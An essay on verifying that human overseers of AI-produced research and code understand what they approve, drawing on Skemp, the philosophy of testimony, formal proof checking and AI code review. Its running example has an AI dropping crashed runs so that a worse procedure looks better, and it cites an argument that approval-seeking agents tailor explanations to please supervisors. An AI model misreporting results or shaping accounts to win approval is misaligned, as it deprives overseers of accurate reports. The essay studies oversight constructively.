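# Verifying Human Understanding When AI Can Supply the Answer

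## Why a correct answer no longer shows that a person understands

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the *overseer* is responsible for judging an AI system's work, and approving or rejecting it, before anyone relies on it. For example, an engineer might approve a change that an AI made to a program, or a research lead might sign off an analysis that an AI ran. Overseers can do this only if they understand the work, and employers, regulators and auditors may want to check that they do. Whoever checks this is the *examiner*.

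Examiners cannot see understanding directly, so they infer it from a person's answers. Until recently, a correct, well-explained answer was fair evidence of understanding, because producing one usually required it. Candidates could memorise a model answer, copy a neighbour or pay someone else to write the essay, but these methods took effort and tended to fail when the examiner asked something slightly different. An AI assistant can now supply the answer and an explanation in seconds, and can reply to most follow-up questions.

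Suppose, for illustration, that half of a group of overseers understand the work. Without AI help, 90% of those who understand it answer a question correctly, as do 10% of those who don't, so 90% of correct answers come from people who understand. If everyone has an AI assistant, these rates rise to 95% and 90%, and only about 51% of correct answers come from people who understand. That is barely more than the 50% the examiner could assume before asking the question. The question was a useful test because most people who didn't understand the work got it wrong, but with an assistant most of them get it right.

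### The crashed-runs example

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of a routine procedure makes fewer errors than the old one. An AI system tests both and reports that the new procedure cut the error rate from 8% (16 of 200 runs) to 5% (10 of 200). It gives a plausible explanation for the improvement and recommends switching. The percentages are correct, but the write-up is misleading because the AI started 212 runs of the new procedure and dropped the 12 that crashed before calculating the rate.

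| | Runs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old procedure | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| New procedure, crashed runs dropped | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| New procedure, crashed runs counted as errors | 212 | 22 | 10.4% |

With the crashes counted as errors, the new procedure does worse than the old one and the conclusion reverses.

Dropping runs is not always a mistake. If a power cut stopped all 12, they reveal nothing about the procedure, and 5% is the better figure. If the new procedure itself caused the crashes, then 12 times out of 212 it gave no result at all, and it is hard to call that anything other than an error. In a mixed case the balance tips at seven. Seven crashes caused by the procedure, with the other five left out, make 17 errors in 207 runs, or 8.2%; six would leave the new procedure slightly ahead at 7.8%. So the decision depends on why the runs crashed. (Samples of this size also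 leave plenty of room for chance. A standard test of 8% against 5% gives a p-value of about 0.22, which means that two equally good procedures would fairly often differ by that much. The example sets this aside.)

Suppose two overseers read the write-up. The first can only repeat the error rates, 5% against 8%, and the AI's explanation. The second sees that the result depends on the dropped runs, and would withhold approval until somebody finds out why they crashed. If an examiner asks only what the experiment found, the two may give the same answer, word for word. The first overseer is *relaying*, which means passing on an AI's answer or explanation without being able to say what would make it wrong or how it would change in a different case.

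Asking a harder question, the natural remedy, helps less than it once did. The examiner might ask what could be wrong with the analysis, but an overseer with an AI assistant can ask it the same question. The assistant may well name the dropped runs, and the overseer can then read out the answer that seemed to show real understanding.

### How much of the work AI now does

The problem is most pressing at the companies that build the leading AI systems, because AI now does much of their research and programming while their staff oversee it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code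 are included. OpenAI and Google have given similar figures, 80% and 75%, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

These shares show who wrote the code, and an engineer could in principle read and understand every line of it, but the volume makes that harder. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. It also warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But quantity determines how much a reviewer has to read. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that about 2,500 changes landed each day in Anthropic's main shared code repository in May, and that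 the daily count had passed 30,000 by September. At ten minutes a change, reading them all would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each.

The change extends beyond programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the running time of its AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own) with the hours its people work. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. OpenAI says that its people still choose what the research should aim at and which findings to follow up, and still decide whether to expand, halt or release a system, which is the work of an overseer. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work as of August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues note that "leads" is defined to mean that the AI completes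 most of a task from a high-level request while the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that a person can meet this definition without understanding the outputs.

Some researchers say they have stopped following the work closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that there was no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first had produced, and that people had still been reading the code a generation or so of models earlier. Anthropic quotes an unnamed employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".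 Three accounts can't show how common this is, and Anthropic notes that its employees' quotations reflect individual views, but the accounts do show that it happens even among people with strong professional reasons to avoid it.

There is also evidence that overseers are still paying attention. In the six months that OpenAI studied, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But Bodkin and colleagues observe that a count of interventions does not show whether a researcher understood the code or just saw a bad result and asked for another try.

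Engineers at Anthropic dispute that reading code matters so much. Wang describes how the team behind Claude Code, the company's programming tool, has moved most of the reading to machines. One set of AI agents looks for bugs in each proposed change, another set votes on whether the bugs are real, and a classifier decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none. The team aims to merge most changes with at most one person involved, who can be the author. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. The team sees whether a human read the code as an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with it. Addy Osmani, who co-wrote the post with Wang, had once advised programmers to review every line that an AI generates. He withdrew that advice in his newsletter piece *The Code Nobody Reads*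 (2026), though he still wants a person to own each decision to ship. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights a stronger claim by the team, that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

Anthropic's review of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents supports the case for machine reading. It found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs, which its own engineers had let through. Still, the measures that the Claude Code team watches, changes undone and incidents, detect a fault only after it has broken something. The AI's analysis in the crashed-runs example would break nothing. The code runs, the percentages are right, and the team switches to a worse procedure without any warning. A falling rate of undone changes is good evidence about software that fails visibly, but much weaker evidence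 that the person approving a research result knows what the result depends on.

Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without comprehension meaningless, so they propose comprehension audits, which are independent oral examinations of the people responsible for AI-produced research. "Meaningless" may be too strong, because an organisation can still hold an approver to account even if they understood nothing. But one can still accept the narrower point that approval alone no longer shows that anybody understood what was approved.

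### Why mathematics education is a useful precedent

Mathematics teachers faced a version of this problem decades ago, with simpler machines. A calculator does arithmetic on numbers the user enters. A computer algebra system (CAS), which can be software or a more advanced calculator, manipulates symbols, so it can solve an equation or differentiate a formula exactly. A language-model assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, takes a request in ordinary language and returns text, code or a whole analysis. It can also explain its answer and respond to questions about it.

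An examination candidate who differentiates x² sin x with pen and paper needs the product rule and the derivatives of both factors, so the correct answer, 2x sin x + x² cos x, is decent evidence that the candidate knows them. If the candidate has a computer algebra system, the same answer shows only that they can type the question into it. Mathematics educators therefore had to decide what the working had been for. If the aim was to find out whether candidates could differentiate by hand, the software had to be banned from the examination. If differentiation was only a step towards something else, such as finding the dimensions of the cheapest tin can, candidates could use the software, but the marks had to be given for the parts of the problem that it did not do.

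Examiners of overseers face the same choice. An overseer has to know that the 12 crashed runs might belong in the calculation, but can get help dividing 22 by 212. Testing the division won't show whether the overseer knows about the crashed runs.

The precedent has limits. With a calculator or computer algebra system, the candidate must still turn the problem into something the machine accepts, and how they do that reveals a good deal about what they know. A language-model assistant accepts the question as the examiner wrote it. It also explains its answer, so asking candidates to show their working no longer reveals whether they did the work themselves. And a mathematics examiner normally has the right answer in advance, while someone examining an overseer may be asking about research that nobody has checked.

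The pace differs as well. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum essay of July 2026, asserts that the calculator took a generation to dull mental arithmetic, whereas AI is changing expert performance within months. The essay gives no evidence for the claim about calculators, but its argument about overseers doesn't depend on it. The essay argues that people stay competent to judge a task by doing it, and AI is now doing it for them. If that is right, an overseer who could have spotted the dropped runs when first appointed may miss them after two years of approving AI-run analyses, and a certificate from the time of the appointment would not show the change.

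## What separates understanding from relaying

Before examiners can tell whether an overseer still understands the work, or ever did, they have to decide what counts as understanding. An overseer can have the right answer, have heard the reason from someone reliable, and feel that it makes sense, yet still only be relaying it. In everyday speech, people use "understand" for any of these.

### Rules without reasons

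Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, argued that mathematics teachers were using the word "understanding" for two different things. *Relational understanding* means knowing both what to do and why. *Instrumental understanding* means having a rule and being able to use it, which Skemp had earlier dismissed as "rules without reasons". He credited the distinction to Stieg Mellin-Olsen of Bergen University. A pupil who is told that area is length times breadth, and then gets a page of answers right, will insist that he understands, and in the instrumental sense he does.

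The difference shows when the question changes. Peter Burney, a student teacher who suspected that his class did not really follow what they were doing, asked them for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. They answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they told him that area is always in square centimetres. (The correct figure is 27,432 square centimetres, about 91 times as much.)

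Skemp tried to help a boy who multiplied decimals by dropping the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and putting the point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two numbers combined. The method works for multiplication, but the boy also used it for division. He turned 4.8 ÷ 0.6 into 48 ÷ 6, got 8, and moved the point two places to make 0.08, when the answer is 8. He had also learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the other two and subtracting from 180°. He got ten of these right, so an examiner who stopped there would have given him full marks, but he then applied the same method to exterior angles and got the next five wrong.

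Skemp compared the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. On his first visit he learned a few fixed routes, such as the way from his lodgings to a colleague's office. Later he explored and built a mental map. A person who knows only a fixed route is lost after one wrong turn, because they have no map from which to work out another. But someone watching Skemp walk from one place to another could not have told whether he was following a fixed route or using his map. For the same reason, he thought it very hard to infer from what a pupil wrote how the pupil had arrived at it.

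He also acknowledged that rules are easier to learn and often quicker and more reliable, and that even mathematicians who know the reasons use them. An overseer who has learned to always count crashed runs as errors would catch the omission in the crashed-runs example, perhaps faster than someone who reasons it through. But if a power cut had stopped those runs, the same rule would lead the overseer to reject the better procedure.

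Skemp's pupils knew the rule but not the reason for it. An overseer with an AI assistant can easily read out the reason too, so an examiner has to look at what the overseer can do with it.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills lists what people can do when they understand why something is so. They can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion when given the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones.

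Suppose the new procedure caused the 12 crashes, so the AI's 5% figure is misleading. An overseer who understands why could read a report of a drug trial that covers only the patients who finished the course, and see that the drug may look better than it is if side effects made the others stop. An overseer who is only relaying the AI's explanation of the crashed runs could follow it, and even rephrase it, without seeing any connection to the drug trial.

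Philosophers who study knowledge largely accept lists of this kind. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports considerable agreement that understanding why includes the abilities to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. She argues, however, that these abilities are not practical know-how of the sort a craftsman has. For an overseer, then, understanding a piece of work means being able to explain what its conclusion depends on, say what would make it wrong, and work out how it would change in a different case. People have these abilities to different degrees, and how much an overseer needs depends on the decision.

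Understanding in this sense is more than true belief. An overseer who rejects one analysis in ten at random will sometimes be right to reject one, but only by luck. Understanding also differs from knowledge gained by *testimony*, the philosophers' term for learning something by being told it. Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2015) quotes an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire and could not say, for instance, whether switching off the electricity would have prevented it.

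People don't use "know" and "understand" consistently enough to mark this boundary. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, points out that somebody in the boy's position might say that they understand why the house burned down but not how the fire started, or just as naturally that they know the wiring was the cause but don't really know why the house burned down. An examiner will learn more by asking how the wiring started the fire than by asking which word fits. The example also shows that people can know the result they relay. An overseer who repeats a reliable AI's conclusion may well know that it is true, but still can't tell when the AI is wrong.

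The *feeling* of understanding is also distinct from understanding itself. Hazlett describes a driver whose car lurches and strains until he realises, with an "a-ha!", that the parking brake is on. That feeling results from understanding and is not part of it. People often understand without the feeling, as when someone comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing a piece of it and knows what happened. The feeling also occurs without understanding, as with Skemp's pupil, who said "Oh, I see" on hearing the formula. So an examiner who asks overseers whether they understand mainly learns how they feel, and people often overrate their own understanding.

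### Whether an explanation can pass understanding on

An overseer will often have seen the reasons for a result only in the AI's explanation. Whether that can be enough for understanding depends on an older dispute about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them things. According to Malfatti (2020), the standard view is that they cannot, or at least not in the way they pass on knowledge. Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher who holds this view, allows only that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions in which a student comes to understand.

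Hills agrees with her on the grounds that understanding involves abilities, which come from practice. The father can tell his son about the wiring, but that alone won't enable the son to work out what would have happened if the electricity had been off.

Boyd disagrees, arguing that this view seems right only because philosophers pick difficult examples. Some things are easy for anyone to understand, and others are easy for a particular person because of what they already know. In baseball, a pitcher may deliberately let a strong hitter walk to first base because the next batter is weaker. Someone who has never seen the game will struggle to see why. A keen fan who has lost track of who bats next needs only that fact and, on Boyd's account, can get the understanding directly from whoever supplies it.

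Hazlett attacks the argument from abilities. He argues that people can predict what a climate policy would do because they understand why the climate is changing, so the ability results from the understanding and isn't part of it. He also doubts that abilities always take practice. The cook Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done a piece of meat is by comparing its firmness with the muscle below their thumb, which tightens as they bring more fingers to meet the thumb. People who hear this can do it on their first try. The example is of limited help, though, because the ability it gives is instrumental in Skemp's sense. Someone who learns the trick can tell rare from medium without knowing why meat gets firmer, and would be guessing if asked whether it works for fish.

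Hazlett agrees that understanding requires these abilities, so an examiner can conclude that a person who lacks them doesn't understand, without settling whether understanding explains the abilities or the reverse. Boyd's point about the listener matters more in practice. Two overseers can read the same explanation from an AI, and the one with enough background understands the analysis, while the other can only repeat a sentence about it.

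Four kinds of overseer put the definition under strain.

### The overseer who has memorised every explanation

Suppose an overseer asks the assistant for every question an examiner might raise about the analysis, then memorizes the answers. One answer is that the conclusion reverses if the new procedure caused the crashes. The overseer can now say what would make the result wrong, which someone who is only relaying was supposed to be unable to do.

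They have a large stock of routes through Skemp's town. Suppose the examiner now adds that the old procedure had also crashed, and that the AI had left out those runs too. If the assistant did not foresee that question, the memorised answers are no help, but someone who understands why the dropped runs mattered can see that the comparison needs redoing. A longer list of answers would make the gap harder to find, but new facts can combine in more ways than anyone can prepare for. The definition therefore has to concern what an overseer can work out, including in cases they have not met before, and not just whether they can recite a correct condition.

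### The overseer who knows the method but not the case

A statistician may know how missing data distort a comparison but not know that this AI dropped 12 runs. They understand the method but not yet the analysis, because they can't say what its conclusion depends on.

Hazlett allows for partial understanding of this sort. Someone might grasp how the Comanche dominated the Great Plains without knowing why they sought to, and so understand the episode only in part. A single sentence about the missing runs would complete the statistician's understanding, as the name of the next batter does for the baseball fan. Until they have it, whether they are relaying depends on how they answer. A statistician who says "I'd need to know how many runs the AI started" is using what they understand, while one who vouches for the 5% because of their general expertise is relaying the AI's figure. An overseer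 approves a particular piece of work, so they have to understand that particular piece.

### The overseer who understands only while the assistant is open

Some overseers may be able to answer every question about an analysis with the assistant open, but hardly any once it is closed. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which are what a person achieves while using it, from effects *of* it, which are what stays with the person when they later work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998) illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist who plays more rhythmically while it ticks shows an effect *with* the metronome, and one who has a better sense of rhythm afterwards shows an effect *of* it.

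This overseer has effects with the assistant but few effects of it. Whether that counts against them depends on whether ability belongs to the individual or to the person and machine together, a question Salomon and colleagues also raised.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, gave a well-known argument for the joint answer. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts, such as a museum's address, in a notebook he always carries. They argued that Otto believes the address is correct even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. The philosopher Brie Gertler notes that the same reasoning could make a calculator part of a person's thinking if they kept it clipped to them and used it all the time. An overseer could likewise argue that an AI assistant is part of their thinking, because it is always available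 and they rely on it constantly. Taking it away for an examination would then be like testing Otto without his notebook.

One reply is that the tool does not think. Dror and Harnad (2008) argue in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* that people can do more by handing some mental work to a machine, but that this does not give the machine a mind. The overseer can accept that and still say that the job requires only performance.

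The conditions that Otto meets are a bigger problem for the claim. A passage of the paper quoted in *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* gives four: he regularly consults the notebook, he can easily access its contents, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and the information is there because he endorsed it earlier. An assistant's account of a new analysis fails the last condition because the overseer has never seen it before, although Clark and Chalmers thought that condition was debatable. Automatic endorsement is a more serious difficulty, because an overseer who automatically endorses what the AI says is no longer overseeing it. But automatic endorsement may not be necessary either. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes a man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, though they are always right, and it would be odd to conclude that his memory is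 not part of his mind.

A better reply, which doesn't depend on where the mind ends, is that the overseer may have to judge the tool itself. Otto can use his notebook to find the museum, but if he doubts that he wrote the address down correctly, rereading the entry won't help, and he has to call the museum. Similarly, if an assistant wrote the analysis and also supplies everything the overseer knows about it, the analysis has had no independent check. Calling the assistant part of the overseer's mind makes this worse, because the same mind would then have written and reviewed the analysis.

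*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) argues that an AI agent that measures its success by approval will check its work against a model of what its supervisor accepts, which may differ from what the task requires. An explanation shaped by that model can satisfy the supervisor even where the work is weak.

The reply does not apply to every tool. A calculator that divides 22 by 212 and a program that displays the log of runs had no part in the analysis, so the overseer can safely depend on them. A different AI model falls somewhere in between, because it may catch the first model's mistakes or may make the same ones. But an overseer who can explain the work only with help from the system that produced it, or from a copy of that system, does not understand the work in the way their approval implies.

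### The overseer who learned everything from the AI

Suppose instead that an overseer who knew nothing about missing data spends an afternoon with the assistant. They ask why the dropped runs matter and try out examples, and the assistant corrects the ones they get wrong. The next day, they can handle the drug trial and the crashes in the old procedure without the assistant. They understand the subject, even though everything they know about it came from the AI.

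Both sides of the dispute over testimony can accept this. Boyd and Hazlett can say that the explanations themselves may have passed on the understanding, and Zagzebski can say that the assistant did what a good teacher does. So the source of an overseer's knowledge doesn't settle whether they are relaying it. An examiner who marked people down for studying with an AI would penalise some who understand the work.

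The source can still affect whether what the overseer learned is true. Suppose the assistant had told this overseer that a power cut stopped all 12 runs, when in fact the new procedure had crashed. The overseer could reason correctly from that explanation and approve the switch. Boyd notes that philosophers disagree about whether an account must be true for someone to understand something through it. Either way, this overseer has made the wrong decision because they lacked a fact they could have found in the logs. Someone who learned from the AI needs to know which of its statements they have checked against another source.

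### Telling the two overseers apart

The examiner in the crashed-runs example needs signs they can observe. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning approval that would have been given whatever the work contained. He proposes that every important choice in work handed to an AI should come with a statement of what would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. His test of the AI's records is to change something that should alter the choice, change something that should not, and see whether the AI's decision responds as its record predicts. The same idea works for people, except that a person remembers their earlier answers, while a model can take the question afresh each time.

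Suppose the examiner gives both overseers four versions of the facts and asks each time, without letting them use an assistant, which procedure made fewer errors.

| What the overseer learns | New procedure | Old procedure | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new procedure caused all 12 crashes | 10.4% | 8% | Old |
| A power cut caused all 12 | 5% | 8% | New |
| The new procedure caused all 12, and the AI also dropped 10 runs in which the old procedure crashed | 10.4% | 12.4% | New |
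| The new procedure caused all 12, and the AI had listed them in a separate file | 10.4% | 8% | Old |

The overseer who understands changes their answer when the cause of the crashes changes, changes it again when the old procedure also crashed, and ignores the separate file. They don't need the exact percentages to do this. The overseer who can only repeat the write-up has no reason to depart from the AI's answer, and gets two of the four right. An overseer who has picked up the idea that dropped runs are bad, and always sides with the old procedure, also gets two right.

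Other signs of understanding appear before the examiner changes anything. An overseer who understands asks how many runs the AI started, why some are missing, and whether runs of the old procedure are missing too. They can also say what they don't know. "I can't approve this until I've seen why those runs crashed" is better evidence of understanding than a polished account of why the new procedure works, which the AI has already written. Someone tossing a coin would get all four verdicts right one time in 16, so the examiner should ask for the reason behind each verdict or use more cases.

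## How much an overseer needs to understand

An examiner who can tell the two overseers apart still has to decide how much understanding to ask for. Nobody could follow every detail of 30,000 changes a day, so demanding full understanding of everything would stop the work. The argument that oversight needs understanding at all has three premises:

1. Approval protects people only if the overseer would withhold it from bad work.
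2. To withhold it reliably, the overseer must be able to tell bad work from good.
3. For much of the work that AI does, telling bad work from good takes understanding.

Withholding approval improves the average quality of approved work only if the overseer rejects bad work at a higher rate than good work. Suppose an AI produces 100 analyses, ten of them bad. An overseer who approves everything lets all ten through. If the overseer rejects ten analyses at random, the remaining 90 contain nine bad ones on average, which is still one in ten.

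Requiring approval may also lead people to take more care, and it gives anyone harmed a named person to hold to account. But a review encourages care only if the reviewer might notice a fault, and accountability comes after the harm. Lumbroso mentions coding agents that ask a person to approve or deny a command when the person has no realistic way to assess its consequences in the time available. Approval under those conditions does not screen out harmful commands.

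An overseer needs to be able to tell good work from bad, but that is not enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, covers whether overseers have the right information, notice the relevant cues and interpret them correctly. Even an expert on missing data may approve the switch in the crashed-runs example if nobody provides the log, or if they don't notice that it lists 212 runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that an approver has to judge each decision as a task expert while also keeping track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions, and that current interfaces are not designed to support this. So an overseer who passes an examination may still miss errors at work.

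The overseer may not personally need the ability to tell bad work from good. Someone who knows nothing about bridges can refuse any design that fails a load test, because the test separates bad designs from good ones for them. The premise should therefore be that the overseer, or something the overseer can rely on, must be able to tell the difference.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people assisted by AI must retain a minimum understanding of the task for their oversight, autonomy and accountability to remain meaningful. They call this minimum, for a given field or role, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person below it can still sign things off but can no longer govern the system.

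The threshold is lower than the ability to do the task by hand. On this account a software engineer needn't memorise syntax, but does need to reason about what must stay true while the program runs, how it can fail and what its design is for. Lin and colleagues name three capacities that an overseer must have:

- *Verification* is the ability to challenge an output and find the steps that nothing supports. In the crashed-runs example, the overseer asks how many runs the AI started.
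- *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning without the AI's summary, and in limited time. The overseer works out that an error rate depends on which runs count, so the comparison could go either way.
- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise when the task should not go ahead. The overseer refuses to decide until somebody finds out why the runs crashed.

According to Lin and colleagues, strength in one capacity cannot make up for failure in another. If so, an examiner should set a separate pass mark for each, because an average would pass a brilliant analyst who never stops a doubtful project. But the claim is too strong. An overseer who is poor at verification and reconstruction, but knows it, can send every analysis they can't follow to a statistician. Because they approve nothing bad, their boundary awareness makes up for their other weaknesses. Good work has to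 wait, however, and if everything goes to the statistician, the statistician is the real overseer. The claim is more convincing for someone who has to decide alone. Lin and colleagues suggest adding a second reviewer, or moving responsibility elsewhere, when a role can't meet the threshold.

They also claim that oversight often collapses once understanding falls below a threshold, rather than declining gradually with it. While the work is routine, the AI makes up for what the overseer has forgotten. When something unusual happens, the overseer has to work out which assumption failed and can't. They argue for this threshold but do not measure it. Their graph of understanding falling past a critical point is a sketch without data, and they give no threshold value for any job.

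A steady decline could look sudden from outside. Suppose an overseer's chance of catching a problem like the dropped runs starts at 90% and falls by ten percentage points a year, and such a problem turns up only after five years. By then the chance is 40%, so the overseer probably misses it, and the organisation suddenly discovers a loss that was gradual. There may be a real threshold for a single kind of error, since a person either knows that dropped runs can matter or doesn't. But overseers have to watch for many kinds of error, and if they forget them one at a time, the overall decline is gradual. An organisation will still have to choose a cut-off for who may approve what, just as someone has to choose the pass mark for a driving test.

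### Work that people can check without understanding it

The most serious objection to the argument is that some work doesn't need an overseer who understands it. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer with little effort and without redoing the work, from unbounded ones.

Suppose an AI reports that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3, which means that the matrix turns (1, 1) into three times itself. Finding eigenvectors takes some algebra, but checking this one takes only multiplication and addition. The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the result is (3, 3), which is three times (1, 1). Someone given these steps could confirm the answer without knowing what eigenvectors are for.

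Osano also counts checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1 as a bounded check. This check is weaker, because it can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. The AI's 5% in the crashed-runs example passes it, and 10 divided by 200 is 5%. Comparing the number of runs started with the number analysed would take just as little effort and be more useful. But someone has to know that this comparison is worth making, and after finding that 212 runs were started and 200 analysed, someone has to decide what the 12 missing runs mean.

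An unbounded check can't be done by putting the answer into an equation. Osano's examples include deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of growth, and whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Osano argues that these checks take "essentially the competence" needed to produce the work, and often more, since avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting one. Osano's rule is to "let verification set the ceiling", so that people delegate only what they can independently check.

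"Essentially the competence" is probably too high a bar for some of these checks. A person can refute a general claim with one counterexample without knowing how to prove a corrected version. An overseer can ask about missing runs without being able to design the new procedure. Better tools can also turn an unbounded check into a bounded one, as happened with mathematical proof in 2026.

### What a proof checker settles

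A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes how quickly AI has made such proofs practical. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines long and is written in Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians.

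In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem without understanding its proof, which is a clear exception to the idea that checking requires understanding.

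Overseers do need to understand what the theorem says. The Chinese news site 科学网 (ScienceNet), in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), reports that dozens of researchers in the Lean community compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the intended formal statement, and several independent checkers accepted the logic. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it repeatedly. The certificate covers only that statement. Alpöge had announced a proof of the more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, but that proof had not gone through the same procedure.

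Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement, but a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous because Lean will accept the proof. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports a test of an automated prover on 823 problems from a classic analysis text. Of these, 97.6% received a verified proof, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the problem.

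Checking a statement can take expertise of its own. The AI company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the post on Xena, its writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the ones that fit no general pattern.

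Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose answer depends on how "density" is defined. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while a third remains open. Lean can confirm both results but can't show which definition Erdős meant. Bloom, a mathematician, reviewed every statement that AI had translated into Lean for his and Adamczewski's benchmark of open problems.

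A certificate that a theorem is true also doesn't show that the explanation accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. An overseer who read the faulty version and saw that Lean had accepted "the proof" would correctly conclude that the theorem is true but misunderstand why.

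Benjamin Friedman writes that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). That is fair, but Lean is reliable enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. Adapting the method to another problem requires understanding the proof.

Most of the work that overseers approve has no formal statement that experts have agreed on. In the crashed-runs example, a checker could verify that the program divides errors by completed runs, and the program would pass. But that specification leaves out the runs that crashed. To notice this, whoever writes or approves the specification needs to know why dropped runs matter, which is what the overseer already needed to know.

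### Whether AI reviewers could take over

When people struggle to check work, another AI may be able to do it quickly and thoroughly. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft on the same hypothesis, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. GPT-6 Astra took less than four minutes to find a mismatch between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and its Lean version. One estimate in the Lean code required five extra derivatives where the paper required four. But Bastounis and colleagues had already told the model which result worried them and why, so the model confirmed and located a problem that people already suspected.

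A reviewer's blind spots also have to differ from those of the AI it reviews and of other reviewers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 analyses are misleading and one AI reviewer catches 90 of them. A second, equally good reviewer will miss only one of the remaining ten if its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, but all ten if it has the same blind spots. Lumbroso warns that when agents supervise one another in a chain, the errors caused by seeking approval add up unnoticed on the way to the person at the top.

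An organisation can still rely on AI review if it knows how often the reviewer is wrong. For routine code, where there are thousands of changes and faults become apparent, it can count the reviewer's mistakes. The overseer then needs to understand the reviewer's record and its limits, but not each change. For a new kind of research there is no record, and if nobody discovers the mistakes, even a long record will make the reviewer look more reliable than it is.

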